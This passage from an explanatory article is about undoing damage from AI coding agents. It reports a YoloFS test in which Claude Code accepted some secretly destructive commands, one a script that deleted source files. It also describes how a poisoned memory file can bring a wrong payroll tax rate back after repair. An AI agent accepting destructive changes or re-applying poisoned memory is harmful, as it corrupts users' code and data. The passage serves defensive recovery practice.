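YoloFS also shows the agent which files each command changed and lets it undo those changes. Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did something destructive. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes as normal, including a deployment script that deleted the source folder, but the user could still have rejected them. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so unexpected changes were probably easier to notice than in a real project.

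A wrong tax rate is more like those last three cases. The agent was supposed to edit `tax.c`, so a list of changed files would contain nothing surprising. The developer would have to read the new rate and know it was wrong.

On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced how often Claude Code needed the user's permission from an average of 0.9 times per task to 0.4, with a success rate of 99%. It also had little effect on speed, so there is a good case for using a similar system even if a team already records events for forward tracking.

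### What a team can claim after a repair

Repairing every item on the list fixes only the descendants that the search found. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that save memories, skills or instructions and use them later. It points out that one successful path is enough to prove an attack, but proving recovery means dealing with every relevant place where the bad influence could become active again. The survey found little evidence on repairing descendants, or on whether the problem stays fixed once the agent resumes learning.

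Suppose the payroll agent also saved the wrong tax rate in its memory file. The team restores `tax.c`, rebuilds the program and corrects the payslips, but the search misses the memory file because the recorder dropped that write. A week later, another session reads the memory file and puts the wrong rate back, even though every repair was correct.

Checking the files right after the repair wouldn't reveal this. The team should also check the rate after the next build, the next backup and the next agent session that works on the payroll code. Searching the agent's saved memories and instructions for the wrong rate is worthwhile even if none of those files are on the list.

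The team should state the limits of the repair in the incident record. For example, they could write that they repaired everything found by a search that started from the agent's main process and covered two servers up to 09:00 the next day, and that nobody has yet checked the code-hosting service that received the agent's change.
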